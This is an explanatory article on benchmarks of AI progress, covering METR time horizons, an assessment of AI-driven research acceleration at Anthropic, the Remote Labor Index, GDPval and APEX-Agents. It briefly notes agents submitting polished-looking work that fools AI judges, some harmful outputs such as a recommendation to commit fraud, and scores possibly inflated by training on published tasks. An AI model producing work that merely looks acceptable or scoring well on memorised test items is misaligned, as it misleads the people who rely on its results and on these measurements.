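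If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it could be temporary. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success when a model attempts tasks. This training used little of the computing budget at first, so companies could increase it quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. One reader replied that the 80% horizon had already returned to its older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3.

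Popst makes a similar argument in a forum comment, and adds that the ECI started rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. If so, AI could not have started the acceleration, though it could have sustained it later.

The debate resumed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* calculated that if the 80% horizon sped up as much as the index had, it would double every one to two months instead of every three to four. Anthropic attributed the gain to its human researchers and would not give details.

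Todd offers simpler explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One model above the trend may be a fluke, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so it may only have caught up. Anthropic may also have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat such a jump every few months. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old straight line.

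### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can plot only the models that companies have released. METR could see more when Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

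The main published figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to the assessment quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR also draws on other evidence and judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

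If the relation between index points and horizons still held, and Anthropic's earlier pace had matched the 15 points a year that Epoch measured, its models' horizons would now be doubling about every 1.9 months, but no one has measured a doubling time that short.

The assessment's estimate of acceleration depends heavily on three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

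METR lists reasons why the true acceleration might be smaller. The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The latest year may also look faster because it is being compared with a poor baseline. Infobae reports METR's concern that growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, say the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed on some points.

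The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out one of Todd's explanations, at least for the whole period. It roughly estimates that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence.

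Rising inputs could still be part of the explanation. A company's total training compute can grow at a steady rate while the share used for reinforcement learning rises rapidly, as Popst suggests has happened. METR had figures for compute in many areas of training, so it may have good grounds for giving this explanation less weight, but the redactions make its reasoning hard to check. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

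The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Are the steps on these scales equal?

Saying that progress has become 1.9 times as fast requires assuming that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. Temperature has this property, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 31. Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

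According to Lewis, a test score may not be proportional to the skill the test measures, and that skill may not be proportional to the capability people care about. If one student answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but no one would conclude that the first is 50% better. Such distortions can leave rankings intact, but they change the distances between scores and therefore the measured rates of progress.

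The distances on the ECI come from the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, improving from 27% to 50% takes one capability unit, and so does improving from 88% to 95%. On the straight line that Ho and colleagues found to predict equally well, the second improvement would be less than a third as large as the first. We can't tell from the results alone which distances are right.

The size of a gain in time horizon also depends on the scale used. On the enlarged suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two models, released about three months apart, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a little more than one doubling. Most people find the logarithmic description more sensible, but the measurements are consistent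 with both.

Lewis also doubts that the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other when both show acceleration. People who design benchmarks choose tasks that current models can partly solve and the next models might master. If newer benchmarks cover narrower ranges of ability, a small improvement raises the score a lot. The ECI can correct for this by estimating a steeper slope, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Otherwise, steady progress could look like acceleration. METR's researchers also had to choose their tasks with existing models in mind, so both measures could contain the same error.

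The best reply is that the two methods don't share the steps most likely to go wrong, which makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, not by how AI models perform on it. It also tests old and new models on the same suite, so a change in the kind of benchmarks people build can't produce an acceleration in its results. An uneven choice of tasks still could, for example if tasks of a certain length happened to suit recent models.

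Some claims also don't require a scale with equal steps. If agents can complete tasks twice as long as those they could complete four months earlier, that is a fact about tasks, however capability is defined. It can be checked and may be useful in planning. Lewis's objection applies more strongly to METR's 1.9, because that figure is based on distances at two places on a fitted scale. If points near the top of AECI are easier to gain than points further down, the true acceleration is smaller.

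### Testing the steps on METR's tasks

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis makes part of this argument testable. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that can flatten or steepen but can't fall.

Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the next tenfold increase because the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. At every task length, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon.

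Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve by leaving out a fifth of the 79 task families at a time and predicting results on the families left out. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

The flat stretch probably doesn't explain the apparent acceleration. METR's published horizons track Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability almost exactly, so a change of pace in METR's logarithmic chart is also a change of pace in estimated ability.

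The ECI, which uses different tests, allows a rough check of Nguyen and Fithian's suggestion that METR's published time horizons work as an even scale of ability. If they do, each doubling of the time horizon should come with about the same gain in ECI points. On METR's enlarged suite, the time horizons are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 20 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The ECI gain per doubling was 3.8 points from GPT-4 to Sonnet and 4.0 from Sonnet to Opus. On the original suite, however, the gains were 3.4 and 4.9, and three models are too few to settle the question.

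None of this answers Lewis's second objection, that the skill tested may not be the capability people care about. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, and they note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They also see no reason to expect the roughly straight relation found so far between task length and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly beyond that point, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could stop growing while the index keeps rising.

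## Money earned on freelance work

Clients pay for freelance jobs, which is some evidence that a benchmark built from them represents real work. Researchers can also report how much money an agent would have earned.

### How prices change a ranking

A *payout-weighted score* is the total price of the tasks an agent completes, divided by the total price of all the tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

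Here p is the price of a task, and s is 1 if the agent completes it and 0 otherwise. If all the prices are equal, this is the ordinary percent-correct score. If they differ, the two scores can rank agents in opposite orders:

| Task | Human hours | Hourly rate | Price | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 2 | $50 | $100 | Completes | Fails |
| Data entry | 20 | $10 | $200 | Completes | Fails |
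| Product video | 15 | $60 | $900 | Fails | Completes |

Agent A completes 67% of the tasks and Agent B completes 33%. But B earns $900 of the $1,200 (75%), while A earns 25%. Weighting the tasks by human hours puts A ahead again, with 22 of the 37 hours (59%).

The price of a freelance job is roughly the hours a person needs multiplied by an hourly rate, so measuring tasks in dollars means measuring human time weighted by that rate. The rate depends partly on skill, but also on how scarce the skill is, where the freelancer lives and how well each side bargains. If clients pay $60 an hour for video work, they value it, but it isn't necessarily hard for AI.

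### SWE-Lancer

OpenAI introduced this kind of scoring in February 2025 with SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) puts the total payout at about $1 million. In the coding tasks, an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature and earns the payout if the program passes a set of tests. SWE-Lancer also has managerial tasks, which *sudo L7* (2026) describes as choosing among proposals for how to do a job. The agent earns the payout for these if it makes the same choice as the original manager.

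OpenAI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, which failed most of the tasks, according to eWeek. Sonnet did best and would have earned over $400,000. On the public half of the benchmark, it earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800, or 42%, according to The Decoder. Discover Magazine reported that the models did better on the managerial tasks than on the coding tasks, where their fixes often left the underlying problem in place. The dollar total doesn't show this difference because it combines payouts for choosing proposals with payouts for writing code.

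These results are weak evidence about current agents because all three models date from 2024. Researchers have since applied the idea to other kinds of work. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark made from Upwork jobs, names SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index as predecessors.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Its 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, with a total price of $143,991.

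Most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each project consists of a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a set of five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another is a web game in which falling objects merge. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

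The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the averages are 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects are very large. The most expensive one cost $22,500. An agent that completed only that project would have automated 0.4% of the projects but earned 16% of the money.

On logarithmic scales, price and human time have a correlation of 0.785, so time accounts for about 62% of the variation in price. The rest reflects differences in hourly pay and errors in the figures, which the freelancers reported themselves. The average price and average time imply a rate of about $22 an hour, but the freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned about $10 an hour over their Upwork careers. The projects may have paid unusually well, or some reported prices may be too high.

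An agent receives the brief and the input files, cannot ask questions, and submits its own version. Three human evaluators compare this with the professional's version and each judge whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equally good, or find it better. The majority verdict counts. Evaluators overlook minor flaws in the agent's work if the professional's work has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues had tried checklists, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

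The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the agents' work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more informative. They re-examined every success, and two of them reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects without finding any that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But a sample of 50 can't rule out a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

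### Four scores from one set of projects

The *automation rate*, the main RLI score, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. *Dollars earned* is the total price of those projects. For the Elo ratings, evaluators compare two agents' work and choose the version that is closer to acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The human professionals have a fixed rating of 1,000. The first results were:

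| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of total price | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | 441 |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | 454 |
| GPT-5 (computer use) | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% | 431 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | 411 |

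Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 did in its command-line harness, but earned less. In the computer-use harness, GPT-5 earned as much from two projects as Grok 4 did from five. Every agent's share of the money was smaller than its share of the projects, so the projects they completed were mostly low-paying.

With two to six successes per agent, a single project can change their ranking. The Elo ratings also use projects that both agents failed, so they contain more information about weak agents. But they don't convert accurately into automation rates. Manus was rated 491 points below the professionals, which implies it should win 5.6% of comparisons with them, more than twice its automation rate. Each agent has a single rating that has to fit all its comparisons, and Manus's rating fits its comparisons with the professionals badly.

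The fourth score, *autoflation*, is the percentage by which the total cost falls if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable version of each project:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(\text{human price}_i,\ \text{cheapest successful agent's cost}_i)}{\sum_i \text{human price}_i}$$

If no agent succeeds, the buyer pays the human price. Suppose each attempt at the three tasks in the first example costs $20. If only Agent A is available, the three tasks cost $940 instead of $1,200, and autoflation is 22%. If only Agent B is available, they cost $320, and autoflation is 73%.

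Scale Labs' public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines a similar measure called cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. Agent A scores 57% on that measure and Agent B scores 33%. The order reverses because a $100 logo counts as much as a $900 video in this average.

### From 2.5% to 16%

The best automation rate rose sixfold in about eight months:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
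|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The first reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when access to the model ended. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic suspended access after a US government directive on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. By late July the Center reported a score of 15.8%. The two percentages are consistent with 35 successes out of 218 projects and 38 out of all 240.

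With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval around the 15.8% score runs from about 12% to 21%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is about two logits (units of log-odds), and another gain of that size would take the score to 58%. The July ranking predates GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents may already be well above 15.8%. In November, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* still described scores as being in the low single digits, which was out of date.

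Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also became more generous. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and was capped at $30, and sessions in the computer-use harness ended after an hour by default. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the 2026 setup, in which agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. No one has published a test of the 2025 agents in this setup, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better models.

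### How agents fail

In roughly 400 evaluations from 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some submissions had several of these faults. One agent made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

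Later failures are harder to spot. When a client wanted a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Fable 5's engagement ring design looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were below professional standard.

Such faults also mislead AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier agents. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the agents almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.90). Similar errors may have inflated Fable 5's lead over human professionals on GDPval-AA, which is also judged by AI.

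### Long software horizons and low automation rates

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, slightly longer than the median RLI project takes. If that horizon applied to freelance work in general, the model should have completed about half of the projects, but it completed 10 of 240.

The main reason is probably the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software, but many RLI projects require agents to judge images, sound or movement, and to operate graphical programs. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work. They also left out several categories in which agents might have done better, including mobile and desktop app development. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. An automation rate of 15.8% is therefore not the share of all remote work that agents can do.

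The quality standard also differs. METR counts code that passes its tests as a success even if the code is ugly, while an RLI submission has to match an experienced specialist's finished work. Many of the people who set METR's human times were new to the task, whereas RLI times come from specialists, who need fewer hours for the same work.

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the RLI results, but the agents' success rates stayed flat or increased slightly as human time rose. In METR's formula, the slope β would then be zero or negative. With a slope of zero, the predicted success rate is the same for every task length, so the formula gives no time horizon. The agents failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

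### Costs, changing prices and partial help

Dollars earned leaves out the costs of computing and human oversight. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, separates the value of the work from the return that remains after those costs. The RLI figures allow a rough estimate of that return for Manus. At the average cost of $2.34 per project, attempting all 240 projects would cost about $560. Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on each judgment, or about 46 hours for the whole set, which would cost around $1,000 at $22 an hour. That would leave about $150 of the $1,720 Manus earned. A real client would probably take longer to check the work, because they would have no professional version to compare it with.

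The stronger agents complete more projects but can cost far more to run. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average human price of $633. The actual cost was probably lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that most projects would finish within it.

Prices also change as automation spreads. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's generative-AI contracts rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%. Upwork's managers acknowledged that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes most RLI projects.

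SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Hourly rates became more predictive of who got hired, while education, experience and client ratings became less predictive. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

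Mazeika and colleagues use each project's original price, which keeps the scores of older and newer agents comparable, but these prices may no longer match what clients would pay. If AI cuts the price of a $100 logo to $20, an agent that can make the logo still earns $100 on the index.

The RLI gives no credit for partial help. An agent that draws an accurate floor plan may save an architect hours, but it earns nothing if the client would reject the renders that go with it. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gives partial credit by multiplying each task's estimated price by the agent's score, so an agent that scores 80% on a $500 task earns $400. This can overstate the benefit, because a professional may have to redo the whole task to fix the remaining 20%.

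Payout-weighted scores can also saturate, since no agent can earn more than the total price of the projects. RLI excludes work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team, so even a perfect score would not cover it. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation.

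### Vending-Bench: profit in a simulated business

In a simulated business, an agent can keep earning instead of working through a fixed list of projects. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

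The score has no fixed maximum, though the number of simulated customers and what they will pay limit the profit. Results can vary a lot between runs because an early mistake reduces the money available for everything that follows. In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five runs with an average of about $2,200, but its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with, so an owner who saw only the average would miss the risk of a loss. Because Andon Labs designed the customers and suppliers, a profit in this simulation doesn't show what the same agent would earn in a real shop.

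## Professional work samples judged against experts

Nurses, lawyers and financial analysts rarely sell their work one project at a time, so most of it has no freelance price. Researchers can still test agents on it with *work samples*. A practitioner writes a task from experience and completes it to produce a reference. An agent does the same task with the same instructions and files. Other practitioners then choose the better of the two products without knowing which is which.

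### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applied this method to 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI ran the test, and its own models were among those tested.

GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled every task that a US government database lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

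The task writers had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI rejected about nine in ten applicants. Each task went through about five rounds of human review. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim into a single report. OpenAI has published the instructions and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the 2025 win rates come from this subset.

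Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at seven hours of expert work. Their appendix gives higher averages, 9.5 hours for the public tasks and 8.6 for the full set, but a few very long tasks raise them. The median is five hours for the public tasks and four for the full set. The task writers estimated all of these times, and other experts checked the estimates, whereas METR mostly timed people as they worked.

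### How well the graders agree

Graders worked in the occupation that the task was drawn from, and each comparison took them more than an hour. They may sometimes have guessed which work sample was the agent's, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score g of 1 if the grader preferred the agent's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the expert's. For two graders of the same product,

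$$\text{agreement} = 1 - |g_1 - g_2|$$

Experts often disagreed about which product was better. Their agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if each grader had picked a side by coin toss. Two graders who chose the same side counted as 100% agreement, and a pair in which one chose the agent and the other declared a tie counted as 50%.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The grader did worse when judging work from the strongest OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to rate output like their own more highly. It also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts as graders.

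### From 48% to 85%

For the first results, seven models each attempted every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its work judged at least as good as the expert's. It did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

The harness and the prompt also affected the results. Claude ran in Anthropic's own app, while OpenAI's models ran with web search and a code tool. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them, it looked at images of its own documents in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

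Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI ran all the evaluations in this table:

| Results published | Agent | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| By February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The April figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, gives no GDPval score for that model and instead reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

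Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI, has independently run GDPval on 213 of the public tasks. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 88.3% on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, and the next four agents scored between 86.6% and 87.0%. Mercor doesn't explain there how it grades the tasks, so these percentages may not be comparable with OpenAI's. On Mercor's harder version, which has 132 additional tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.7%, though they were less than two points apart on the original.

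### What a 50% win rate means

When ties count as successes, an agent exactly as good as the experts scores above 50%. For example, if graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it scores 60%. Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, which put it behind the experts, whose work graders preferred in the other 52.4% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%.

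Even true parity only describes how often an agent wins, not how badly it loses. Suppose two agents each win half of 100 comparisons. When Agent A wins, its work is worth $20 more to the client than the expert's, and when it loses, $20 less. Agent B has the same results, except that three of its losses each cost the client $10,000. On average, A's work is worth the same as the expert's, while B's is worth about $300 less per task.

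Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version. The experts called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. They rated about 29% unfit for use, including the catastrophic cases. The largest group was usable but weaker than the human version. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better.

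If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, then nearly 2% of all its work was catastrophic. The study has no matching figure for the human experts, who presumably also make serious mistakes sometimes. Newer agents may make fewer such mistakes than GPT-5, but a higher win rate alone isn't enough to show that.

### The cost of checking and redoing work

GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. Most of that advantage disappears once a person has to check the result and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time for someone who tries the agent once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

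$$T = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

Here M is the agent's time, R the time to review its work, H the time an expert needs to do the task, and w the win rate. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert saves about 44 minutes, or 11%.

The same formula shows what a higher win rate would be worth if nothing else changed:

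| Win rate | Expected time | Speed compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 28% | 404 minutes | the same |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 75% | 215 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

An agent that wins less than about 28% of the time wastes more time than it saves. Even an agent that always wins makes the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing each product still takes 109 minutes. Further gains would have to come from faster review, or from trusting the agent enough to skip the review.

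The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that the reviewer always notices bad work, which is optimistic when experts agree only 71% of the time, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In the other direction, it assumes that people redo rejected work from scratch, when they could often repair it, and that nobody needs to review an expert's work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated that asking GPT-5 again after each failure raises the speed-up to 1.39 times. They assumed that every new attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 always fails on the same tasks, repeating them only adds review time.

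### APEX-Agents: checking facts instead of comparing products

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes Mercor's own benchmark of 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, taking roles such as partner and analyst, sending emails and producing spreadsheets and reports. An agent has to find what it needs among the files they left, about 166 per project, using applications such as mail, documents and spreadsheets. The benchmark has no head-to-head comparisons.

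In one legal task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders contain documents about the breach, but also files about another client and privacy laws outside Europe.

The professionals who wrote each task also wrote a *rubric*, a list of one to ten statements that an acceptable answer must satisfy. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each statement as met or not met. Vidgen and colleagues had human labels for 747 of these verdicts, and the judge matched 98.5% of them. Checking whether an answer contains a certain figure is much easier than deciding which of two reports is better.

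The tasks are shorter than GDPval's. The experts who wrote them estimated that each would take 1.82 hours on average. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70. GDPval's times are also estimates, so they could be off by a similar amount even though other experts checked them.

Rubrics can produce two scores: *pass@1*, the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion in one attempt, and the *mean score*, the average share of criteria met. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion, its mean score is 80%, but it passes 51% of tasks with three criteria and 33% of tasks with five.

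In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with a Pass@1 of 24.0% and a mean score of 39.5%, just ahead of GPT-5.2. It passed 13.4% of the tasks on all eight attempts. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the attempts, although Vidgen and colleagues found no sign that it favored its own. For every agent, at least 40% of attempts met none of the criteria.

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reports that the public ranking has since switched to the mean score as its main score, so new results should be compared with the 39.5%. In early September 2026, the best scores were 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. In January, banking had the highest Pass@1 of the three. The reversal may be because banking tasks are easier to pass in full, since they average about three criteria and tasks in the other two professions average more than four and a half.

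By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, and Gemini 4 Argon 82.4%. In September no agent can have averaged more than about 64% across the three professions, so the record rose by about 20 points in ten weeks. The rise may reflect better models, but other things also changed. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that Mercor's ranking uses maximum reasoning effort and the newest version of the simulated applications. Mercor also published all 480 tasks in January, along with the rubrics and model answers, and it sells training data produced by the same network of experts. An agent trained on either could score higher without improving as much at unfamiliar work.

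### What two reviewers found in the tasks

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham read the public tasks of GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. The best scores on these benchmarks were then 74%, 30% and 4%, respectively. They found most of the tasks reasonable, but tidier than real work in different ways.

Only the Remote Labor Index consists of projects that clients had bought. GDPval gives an agent exactly the files it needs, which seldom happens in an office. APEX-Agents mixes the relevant files with others, but its task writers could test leading agents on their drafts and make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of what bankers and lawyers do.

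The reviewers also found that more than half of the GDPval tasks depend on the live web. Two of the public tasks had broken links, and about 5% assume a date that has passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is probably easier to write now that the events have been documented.

All three benchmarks give the agent one set of instructions and accept one submission. Nobody answers questions, changes the requirements halfway or expects the agent to know how the company usually does things. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length. GPT-5's results got worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

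Brand and Burnham nevertheless expect the scores to track usefulness. People have to write reports, build financial models and review contracts, and an agent that does these things better is a more useful assistant. They compare the benchmarks with SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow slice of a programmer's job. As coding agents improved, programmers wrote less code by hand and spent more time planning, delegating and checking. High scores on the professional-work benchmarks would imply a similar change in other professions, with people still responsible for whatever the tasks leave out.

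*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study that mapped benchmarks onto the activities that make up people's jobs. GDPval covered the most, at 47.8% of work activities. In the surveys behind Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

### Quality at a given length, length at a given quality

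A time horizon measures how long tasks can get before an agent fails half of them, with the standard of success held constant. GDPval does roughly the reverse by keeping the mix of task lengths fixed and scoring the quality of the agent's work relative to a person's.

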